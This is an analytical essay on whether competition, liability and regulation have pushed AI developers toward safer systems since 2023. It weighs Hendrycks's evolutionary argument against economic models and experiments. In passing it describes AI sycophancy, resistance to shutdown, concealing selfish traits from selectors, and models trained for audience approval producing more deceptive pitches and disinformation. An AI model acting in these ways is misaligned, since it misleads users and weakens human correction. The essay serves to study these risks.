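# Market, liability and regulatory pressures for safer AI behavior since 2023

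## What the 2023 argument predicted and what would count against it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face pressure from customers, who choose between their products, from courts, which can order them to pay for harm, and from governments, which can set conditions on what they sell. Rivals also press them, mostly to release more capable systems sooner. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these pressures on balance make AI systems less harmful, or whether the race between developers outweighs the other pressures.

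Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, gave the pessimistic answer in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (March 2023). Most of the paper concerns a distant danger, that AI agents will come to behave selfishly and displace people. But the argument relies on his claim, which can be checked against evidence, that competition was already weakening the safety properties of AI systems and that the economic incentives for safety were too weak to prevent it.

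### Evolution without biology

Hendrycks starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions do not require genes, and neither does the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in frequency over time. Hendrycks applies the conditions to musical genres, car designs and web browsers as well as to AI.

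Variation among AI systems is easy to find, since many developers build many models and their customers adapt them further. Retention is harder to establish, because a company can train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks argues that even then, developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. He defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates. Companies release improved versions and imitations of products that sell well, and products that nobody wants disappear.

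In the 2023 argument, competition determines which AI systems spread. A selection pressure, in this sense, is anything that makes some AI systems spread faster than others because of their traits, whether through sales, copying or imitation. Machine-learning researchers also apply the term to training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure today. Hendrycks is more concerned with what happens to whole systems once companies can sell them. A counter-pressure is a force that makes safer systems spread more or makes developers change unsafe ones. A lost contract, a lawsuit or a statute can be one.

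Competition would favor useful systems, but a system that only appears useful may sell just as well. As an example, Hendrycks describes a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. People who rate a model's answers during training reward what they believe to be true, so a model can get high ratings by agreeing with their mistakes. He also lists resistance to being switched off, since an owner will keep a system that has become awkward to remove, and a tendency to gain resources and influence. He calls such traits selfish when they help a system spread in ways that harm others. The word doesn't imply intent, since he also applies it to liver flukes.

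Part of Hendrycks's case is a history of AI from chess programs to chatbots. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read, and its parts had separate functions that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and played far better, but nobody could tell from its code how it reasoned. Large language models learned from internet text and acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks writes that humans had less oversight at each step, and that they gave it up because they were competing to build the most impressive system.

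That history is weaker evidence than it seems. Hendrycks lists transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees as the properties lost, but these describe how engineers build a system, and he doesn't measure how often systems harm people. A chatbot could become much less likely to give out bomb recipes and remain as opaque as before. He also gives no sales figures or purchasing decisions to show that buyers, rather than researchers seeking better results, caused the change.

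The historical section has a single sentence on economic incentives for safety, in which Hendrycks grants that some exist but says they are "being outweighed by the desire for performance", to the detriment of many key safety properties. He does not say what the incentives are or how he weighed them. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a magazine version published that May, Hendrycks (2023) added that there were few market incentives for safety research to keep pace with capabilities research, and asked governments to fund safety research.

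A month later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave examples from corporate history. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine in February 2023, and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. In an older example, Ford was under pressure from imports and planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months. The car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. People died, and a jury found Ford liable. Cases like these show that companies in a race sometimes cut corners, but not how often, because they are all disasters. The Pinto verdict is also an example of pressure toward safety, though the overview notes that it came too late for the people who died.

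### Passages that point the other way

Hendrycks's own texts allow a less gloomy reading. In the story near the start of his 2023 paper, the AI agents that do best will break a law when the fine would not exceed the profit. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that an agent told not to get caught has more options than one told never to break the law, and can use them if detection is unlikely or the fines are mild. The size of penalties is therefore a test of the argument. A company that cares only about money breaks a rule when G is greater than p × F, where G is its gain, F the fine and p the chance of getting caught. A fine of $10 million that reaches one offender in ten will not deter such a company if it stands to gain more than $1 million. Hendrycks's reasoning implies that if the fine or the chance of detection rises far enough, the law-abiding system becomes the fitter one.

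His browser example is Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had a near-monopoly and which Microsoft prevented users from removing. It gained a reputation as slow, unstable and open to security threats, and people left it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft eventually dropped it and built a successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. So users left an insecure product, and a rival's better design spread by imitation. The example is limited as evidence for safety because the change took a long time and Internet Explorer also broke web pages and lacked features, so we can't tell how many people would have left over security alone.

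Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs before they enter service, and he reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years. He wants AI rules to be in place before accidents happen, unlike aviation's, which came after them. A table of evolving things at the back of the paper lists regulation among the influences on which car designs spread, so rules can be part of the environment that selects among designs.

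The June overview goes further and proposes legal liability for AI companies, meaning they would have to pay for harm their systems cause. Under strict liability, which applies even to a company that took reasonable care, developers would have reason to reduce risks and buy insurance, and the price of their services would come closer to the full cost, including harm to others. The overview also argues that companies will more readily develop safety measures if they cannot sell without them and if their competitors face the same standard. It acknowledges that companies may still race under regulation, as Boeing did when it hurried out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus in a heavily regulated industry. Testing and pilot training were inadequate, and two crashes killed 346 people.

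Hendrycks concludes that people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", and he treats the strength of the evolutionary pressure as a matter of degree, greater where AI systems adapt fast, vary widely and compete hard. An effective law would therefore confirm his remedy, but it would contradict his judgment that the existing incentives were losing to competition. It would refute his whole argument only if he meant that competition erodes safety whatever anyone does, which is a possible reading but fits the text less well.

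### Buyers, breeders and contracts

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when he could have used the many formal models in biology and economics. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. He pointed out that most of us do not look for ruthless employees, and asked why we should be expected to look for ruthless software. He also wanted the model to assume that people can discipline AI agents by contract, as they discipline human ones. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone to work in your interest when you cannot watch everything they do. Cowen added that if AI agents shirked altogether, people might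 stop investing in them.

Cowen's evidence for the first assumption was that users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 and had taken to version 5 of the image generator Midjourney. In both cases people chose the more capable product, as Hendrycks expected. Pleasing a user is also different from being safe, since a satisfied user may be a fraudster whose victims had no say in the purchase. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) partly shares Cowen's optimism, arguing that AI has no reason to acquire a desire to dominate because people select it for usefulness. The danger it identifies is a submissive system that affirms people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, so that they grow more extreme. Experiments can test how far users reward such flattery.

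Cowen's point about contracts leaves a practical gap, because an AI system has no salary to lose. Its developer and deployer (the organization that uses another company's model in its own product or work) are the ones with money at stake. Contract discipline therefore has to come through refunds, warranties, damages and lost renewals, and it depends on the customer noticing that something went wrong.

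The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) worked out the point about human choice in more detail in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but these are minimal and leave open who or what does the selecting. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, whereas dog breeders have produced meek and obedient ones by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. A species is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and AI systems meet that criterion, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They say Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

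Hendrycks had anticipated this in an appendix. He argued that people who choose AI systems are under competitive pressure, so most of their choices serve to keep them competitive and few are the choices that would most improve safety. If one developer selects against a selfish trait and its product suffers, another developer will keep the trait. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to choose another. A clever enough system might also hide the trait from those selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich reply to the last point that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so Hendrycks assumes the selfishness he is trying to explain.

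Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with historical examples. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and an accident can ruin a carrier. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too. But Boudry and Friederich attach a condition to these examples: competition need not erode safety provided that consumer preferences for safety, strict regulation and liability law supply the selection pressure. One would need to find out whether they do so for AI. Boudry and Friederich note that a reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system has a great many, and that engineers understand planes better than they understand neural networks.

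They conclude only that nobody has made a convincing case that AI systems will have a built-in drive to dominate. They say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and give the example of an army that selects the most lethal AI it can build. Fighting dogs are likewise domesticated but dangerous. A market full of docile systems that do harm on their owners' instructions would be consistent with the theory.

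Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars have since attacked the domestication thesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which then printed his commentary and their reply. It is also unclear how long people will control the selection of AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, "at least initially", which systems get computing power and so which lineages grow.

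Hendrycks's appendix counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, on the ground that competition constrains the people who choose. By that definition, a hospital that rejects an unreliable chatbot for fear of losing patients also counts as natural selection. The definition cannot be used to predict which traits will spread, so the theoretical dispute settles little about the years since 2023. Answering that question requires looking at what buyers, courts and regulators rewarded and punished.

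### Four questions for the evidence

Suppose that a developer changes something after a lawsuit, a scandal or a new law. How much that counts against the 2023 claim depends on four questions:

1. Did behavior or practice change?
2. Can one trace the change to the pressure?
3. Did rivals follow?
4. Did the pressure delay or alter a release?

Safer behavior means fewer harmful outputs or actions by a system in use. A developer's safety practices are what it does to manage risk, such as testing, disclosure and safeguards. Either can change without the other. A company can publish a long test report on a chatbot that goes on giving dangerous advice, and an unannounced update can make the chatbot's advice safer. Most laws and many settlements aim at practices, because a court can check whether a company published a report more easily than it can count harms that did not happen. Hendrycks warns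 about the gap between practices and behavior with the example of Volkswagen, which responded to US emissions tests by installing software that made its engines run cleaner during a test than on the road.

It is harder to establish what caused a safety improvement than to notice it. Developers regularly improve their models for commercial reasons, and a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes even if nobody pressed for safety. A feature announced the week after a lawsuit may have been planned for months, so timing alone is weak evidence. A court order that specifies the change is much stronger evidence, as is a comparison with a similar developer that did not face the same pressure.

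Hendrycks predicted that some developers would take shortcuts and gain an edge over their rivals, though he never denied that others would behave responsibly. His prediction is therefore compatible with one company being careful, whether or not a jury verdict prompted that care. The prediction fails if safer designs spread by imitation, as Chrome's technology did, or if the careful company keeps its customers while the careless one loses them. A law that binds every developer in a market would partly remove the advantage of taking shortcuts, if it is enforced.

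The question about releases is the hardest test for a counter-pressure. Competitive speed is the pressure on a developer to release more capable systems before its rivals do, and it is strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such a company can add a warning or an age check with little effect on its position against rivals, but it weakens that position if it holds back a finished model for three months or releases it without an ability that customers want. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an ideal in which years of testing and monitoring separate one generation of AI from the next. A counter-pressure can matter without achieving that, but if it never changes when a company releases a model or what it releases, it has not reduced competitive speed.

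Answering yes to only the first two questions would show that incentives for safety exist, which Hendrycks granted in 2023. His claim was about their relative strength, so evidence against it has to come mainly from the last two questions.

All four questions need separate answers for two kinds of harm. Everyday product harms include false medical advice, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager, or an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. Catastrophic risks include help with a biological weapon and the loss of human control over AI systems. Markets and courts are better suited to everyday harms, because these happen often enough for customers to notice, a victim can sue, and the company still exists to pay damages and change its product.

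The sequence may break down at the start if the harm is a catastrophe. Hendrycks argued for regulating in advance because a serious AI failure might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Liability also deters less as the damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and any damage beyond that costs it nothing extra. Several years without a catastrophe do not show that the incentives are working, because catastrophes might be rare anyway. Some measures, such as compulsory testing and incident reporting, could help with both kinds of harm. But if a developer makes its chatbot gentler with teenagers after a lawsuit, that gives little indication of whether it would hold back a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

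## What formal models say about safety under competition

A market for AI systems can become safer because customers move to safer products, or because developers change the unsafe ones. These two processes can work against each other. Formal models help distinguish them and identify when a developer that cares only about profit will choose caution.

### Selection and redesign

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cited in 2023, divides the change in an average into those two parts. Give each developer a safety score z, and let w be the factor by which the use of its system grows or shrinks over a year. Then

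Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

A bar or an E marks an average across developers, weighted by each developer's initial share of use. Δz is the change in a developer's own score. The covariance term measures selection, and Cov(w, z) is positive if safer systems tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The other term measures alteration, or how much developers changed the systems people use.

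In an invented example, two developers each have half the market. The careful one scores 0.8 and the fast one 0.4, so the average is 0.60. Over the year, the careful developer's use changes by a factor of 0.9 and the fast one's by 1.1, and a lawsuit makes the fast one raise its score by 0.1. Selection contributes (0.9 × 0.8 + 1.1 × 0.4) / 2 − 0.60, or −0.02. Alteration contributes (1.1 × 0.1) / 2, or +0.055. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.635.

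The lawsuit made people in this market safer. But customers kept moving to the less safe developer, as Hendrycks predicted, and this selection continues to reduce the gain. If the growth factors stay the same and no score changes again, the average falls to 0.620 after the second year, 0.606 after the third and 0.593 after the fourth, which is below its starting value. Pressure that works only through redesign therefore has to be repeated to maintain the gain.

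The equation is true by definition and doesn't explain why customers moved or why a developer changed its product. It also requires a single safety score, which nobody has for real AI systems. It is useful here because it shows that product redesign and shifts in market share need separate evidence.

### When a rushed release pays

Whether a developer redesigns a system, or holds it back for more testing, depends on what haste will cost. Let G be the gain from releasing earlier, Δp the added probability of a serious accident, and C the cost that the developer itself will bear if the accident happens. A rushed release pays if

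G > Δp × C

This has the same form as the condition for breaking a rule and risking a fine, but C now covers everything the developer would lose, including damages, customers and investor confidence. Suppose that skipping two months of tests earns a developer $30 million and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would wait.

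Few developers would have to pay for all the harm they cause. If victims can prove what caused their losses only half the time, the developer's expected liability falls from $50 million to $25 million, and the rushed release becomes profitable. If the developer can pay at most $2 billion from its assets and insurance, its expected liability is $20 million even if victims always win. With both limits, it is $10 million, a fifth of the expected harm.

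Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on this problem and applies it to frontier AI developers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer. He reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies with too little to lose take too little care. He also considers whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, but many of the startups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money.

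Trout nonetheless concludes that bankruptcy limits are not the main problem. His gut feeling is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. He also has a better argument, which uses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so fear of bankruptcy can make it careful if the main threat is an accident. But Evans and Gilpatric found that if poor profits are the greater threat, care drops even below the level that limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI startups are in that position, because they lose money fast and falling behind rivals could bankrupt them long before a lawsuit does. Studies of other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with thin margins,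 which fits his argument, though tight budgets alone could explain those findings.

Causation is hardest to prove when many AI systems interact. A customer who gets false advice from a chatbot can show a transcript, but if thousands of AI agents from different developers together disrupt a market, it may be impossible to tell whose agent caused the damage. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for such harm unless the law changes.

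C also shrinks when the harm falls on third parties who never bought the product. A harmed customer can cancel the contract and warn others, but a person defrauded by someone using a chatbot has no contract to cancel. C then no longer includes lost sales, so any remaining deterrence has to come from courts, regulators or bad publicity.

### Safety along the supply chain

Many developers sell their models to other businesses, which build them into products and deal with the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks who pays for safety in such a chain. His example is competing travel agencies that use one provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines the agency.

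The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much further safety training to do, and finally chooses how much to produce. At every step, each company maximizes its profit given what has already happened. Only deployers pay for accidents directly, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

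A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety training, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly more data lowers the cost. With β at 0.5, a deployer needs four times as much effective safety data to halve the avoidable accident cost. N combines the deployer's own data, k, with the provider's, n, by the rule N = k + n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The provider's data counts for less because it fits the deployer's task less closely. If ρ were 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples would count as much as 100 of the deployer's.

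Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. When one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Its gain from those sales is offset by the other agencies' losses, so agencies that could agree on a common level of safety spending would choose a lower one. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 50 percent more safety data than would maximize their joint profit.

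Firms can invest more in safety than the industry would like and still invest too little. The formula counts an accident only by the money it costs the deployer, so it leaves out harm that nobody proves or punishes, as does C. Tsoy also compares investment with a measure of welfare that adds consumers' gains from the product, but in the main analysis that measure omits the harm accidents do to consumers.

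More competitors do not always mean more safety. Each firm in a crowded market sells less and so gains less from cutting its unit cost. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five lowers the safety level each aims for by about 17 percent. The provider's spending on safety rises instead, because one round of training serves every customer. In a large enough market, the provider can invest so much that deployers add nothing.

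The provider may still invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits all the deployers but it receives only the part of that benefit that it can win in bargaining. If the deployers pay by subscription, do some safety training themselves, and split the gains from the model equally with the provider, then at ρ = 0.5 the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The deployers would be willing to pay it together to do more, but each one bargains alone and would rather let the others pay.

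Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which do not fit the model's formula for accidents. The formula describes harms, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, that happen in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with more training data. The main version also has a single provider and no release date, so it leaves out competition to release quickly. Within those limits, the model supports Cowen's expectation that customers would discipline AI suppliers, at least for everyday product harms that cost the customers money.

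Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment. A minimum below the level that deployers already reach has no effect, and a higher one raises safety. A very strict minimum, however, may lead deployers not to use AI or drive the provider from the market. By contrast, the earlier paper *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak minimum can make products less safe.

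In one formal model, a generalist company builds an AI model and a specialist company adapts it. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the AI model to some level of safety, which the specialist may raise further. Revenue rises with the final level. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each further increase costs more than the last. In the simplest case, with every constant set to 1 and revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25, for a total safety of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

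Suppose a regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The generalist can then stop contributing, and the specialist will supply the whole 0.49 because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A lower floor can reduce safety further. At 0.38, the generalist still does better by contributing nothing, and safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor reduces safety in every game of this type in which both companies share the revenue, and the same effect appeared in their simulations when the companies also invested in performance.

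If the regulator in the same game binds both companies, requiring work of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to this beforehand, but neither could have trusted the other to do its share. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the squared costs and to the lack of a direct model of downstream competition and bargaining. The costs matter because they determine what happens when the upstream company does nothing. In his model, each extra unit of safety data costs the same, so a deployer tops up to its preferred level however little the provider has done. The provider can therefore leave the work to the deployer with or without a weak floor. In the squared-cost game, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 whatever level it starts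 from. Because the specialist won't make up for a generalist that does less, the generalist has to do safety work to protect its revenue, until a floor requires the specialist to do that work instead.

The models also differ in when the companies agree on terms. The generalist and specialist fix their shares before anyone invests, so the generalist keeps its half even after handing all the work to the specialist. Tsoy's companies bargain after the provider has invested, and a deployer that still has to spend a lot on safety will pay a lower fee. Business customers can usually try a model before they sign a contract, which is closer to Tsoy's order. His cost assumption is harder to judge. If some flaws in a model are very expensive to repair downstream, squared costs may be the better description, and a law that binds only deployers would be risky.

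### Newcomers and races

Neither supply-chain model includes rival frontier developers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study how much data an entrant needs to match an incumbent's performance.

Each company trains a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on examples that it can label with either the most useful answer or the safest one. The more examples it labels for safety, the worse the model performs. A company's reputation suffers if its safety violations exceed a limit, which is stricter for the incumbent. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this difference rather than derive it. They reason that a model with hundreds of millions of users has more chances to embarrass its maker in public, and that laws often impose stricter duties on developers that use more computing power.

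Under those conditions, an entrant with no safety limit can overtake an incumbent that has infinite data. The incumbent's safety obligation causes a performance shortfall that more data can't remove, so the entrant needs only enough data to make its own shortfall smaller. If the incumbent's data is finite, the entrant needs less data relative to the incumbent as the incumbent's dataset grows. At a scaling rate estimated from language models, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent when the incumbent's dataset is small. In a middle range, the entrant has to multiply its data by only 8 when the incumbent multiplies its own by 16. Beyond that range, the amount the entrant needs stops growing, however much data the incumbent adds.

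The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it has to be nearly as safe as the incumbent. The size of the advantage depends on the difference in the performance that the two companies could reach with unlimited data. Halving that difference when it is fairly large multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 8, and halving it again when it is smaller multiplies the need by about 15. So a rule that applies to every company protects the careful incumbent, while scrutiny of only the largest company makes it easier for a less careful one to enter. The paper welcomes the extra competition but warns that it brings "a race to the bottom for safety". In terms of the Price equation, a counter-pressure aimed only at the market leader can improve the leader's product while making selection work more strongly against safety.

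It is uncertain how far this applies to real developers. In the model, all users choose the best-performing system, and none pays extra for safety. A hospital or a bank may see reliability as part of performance, which would remove much of the entrant's advantage. The analysis also stops once the entrant has entered, although a successful entrant would become a large company with many users and attract the same scrutiny. Tsoy assumes almost the opposite about the trade-off, that more safety data does not make a model less useful.

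The oldest and bleakest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

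If nobody knows how capable any team is, n teams settle at a safety level of s = μ / (e × n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. The number of teams matters because a team suffers for its own carelessness only if it wins. A team expects to win half the time when there are two teams but only one time in five when there are five, so it has less reason to be careful in the larger race, while cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

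The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With full enmity and μ at 2, so that capability can vary twice as widely as safety, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish test scores for their models, so they are closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities than to the case where they don't. Lower enmity between teams greatly reduces the risk, which falls from 60 to 20 percent if five teams without this knowledge mind losing half as much.

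This model has no customers, courts or regulators, so it describes what competitive speed would do if nothing opposed it. It also has one race and one winner, whereas real developers sell a series of AI models and can do well in second place. If the model adds a penalty for the team that causes a disaster, equal to what success would have earned it, the calculated risk for five ignorant teams at full enmity falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Liability could therefore slow even this race if the team expected to pay, but there might be no court to collect the penalty after the kind of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues have in mind.

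### Reputation, liability and the number of rivals

Economists have studied product safety for decades, mostly in industries other than AI, and their findings on how competition affects it are mixed. Trout groups these findings by who is harmed.

In the simplest models, liability does little to improve safety when the victims are customers. Buyers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so sellers have a reason to make it safe however many competitors they have. This result weakens under more realistic assumptions. If buyers cannot see how safe a product is, sellers tend to take less care than is efficient, and some liability can lead them to take more. A company's reputation can partly make up for what buyers cannot see, but theorists find that it does so less effectively as the number of companies grows.

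Crowding also discourages safety research. The cost comes early and varies little with sales, so a company with a smaller market share has fewer sales to spread it over. But if products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they overspend, as deployers do in Tsoy's model. In data from real industries, more liability sometimes encourages innovation and sometimes discourages it, and in some cases it has had little or no effect on product safety.

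Trout uses hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, as the example of a harm that competition should help reduce. Hallucination annoys customers and keeps businesses from using AI for important work, so a developer that solved it would win sales.

In theory, liability matters much more for harm to third parties, because buyers have no selfish reason to pay for a stranger's safety. The effect of competition is also unclear here. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. Trout expects frontier developers to neglect rare catastrophes in particular, because preventing them brings no dependable market advantage and the research needed is expensive, slow to bring a return, and produces ideas that rivals can copy.

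A bad accident might also damage every developer's reputation. Trout compares this possibility to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. All developers would benefit from preventing such an accident, but each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. In the break-even condition, C includes the careless developer's own losses but not its rivals' losses.

Trout proposes insurance as a way to make developers bear more of the cost of accidents. But insurance can also make a company careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. American car insurers went further and jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout believes insurers could do the most good by covering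 large accidents that harm third parties, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. He also believes developers will not buy enough of this cover voluntarily, so he recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that the developers own together.

Most of Trout's case rests on theory and on other industries, and he doesn't estimate how much safer AI would become. He also doubts that premiums alone would slow a race for first place. A premium that exactly matches a developer's expected losses leaves it with the same choice between speed and safety. To change that choice, insurers would have to impose their own safety standards or pay for the research that developers neglect, and even then Trout expects them to secure only a minimum level of safety.

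## Experiments on what users and audiences reward

The formal models required assumptions about what buyers want. In Tsoy's, travel agencies pay more for a safer AI model because accidents cost them money, while in Jagadeesan and colleagues', every user picks the best performer. Researchers can test such assumptions by offering people, or programs that imitate people, a choice between AI systems that differ mainly in one trait.

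### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for approval in simulated sales, election and social media markets and measured whether the models became less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou told the models to be as persuasive as possible while staying faithful to the source. For each market, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

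OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini served as the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each character, it read two competing messages, wrote some thoughts about them and picked one. El and Zou used these responses to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model trains only on the winner. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought, which may help it learn which parts of a message worked.

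To measure misbehavior, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer yes-or-no questions about every test message. The question for sales pitches was whether the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice, a phrase from US consumer protection law. El and Zou counted any number or statistic that did not appear in the source as disinformation. Two other questions covered whether campaign statements used populist language and whether posts encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers to each question by hand and agreed with 18, except on the question about dangerous acts, where they agreed with 16.

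"Moloch's Bargain" reports that, in simulations, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9 percent more votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and on social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

The figures in each pair are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3 means that the trained model beat its untrained version in 56.3 percent of contests. The increases in misbehavior are relative to a starting rate that was usually low. The share of Qwen's posts containing invented numbers nearly tripled after training, from 1.66 percent to 4.79 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from about 2.3 percent of pitches to 2.6 percent.

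Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from a version of Llama whose deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7 percent. The 4.9-point gain in votes was Llama's, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation was Qwen's. Matching each gain with the behavior of the same trained model gives a more mixed picture:

| Market | Model and training | Gain in points | Deceptive pitches or disinformation |
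|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Misbehavior rose in most cases, but Llama won more engagement on social media while inventing fewer numbers. The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by an average of 19 percent, and so did deceptive pitches, by an average of 18 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

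It is less clear that the audience was rewarding deception. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose by 57 percent, from about 9 to 15 among the 1,024 test products, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. Because the win rate barely changed, the added deception looks more like a side effect of the training than something buyers favored.

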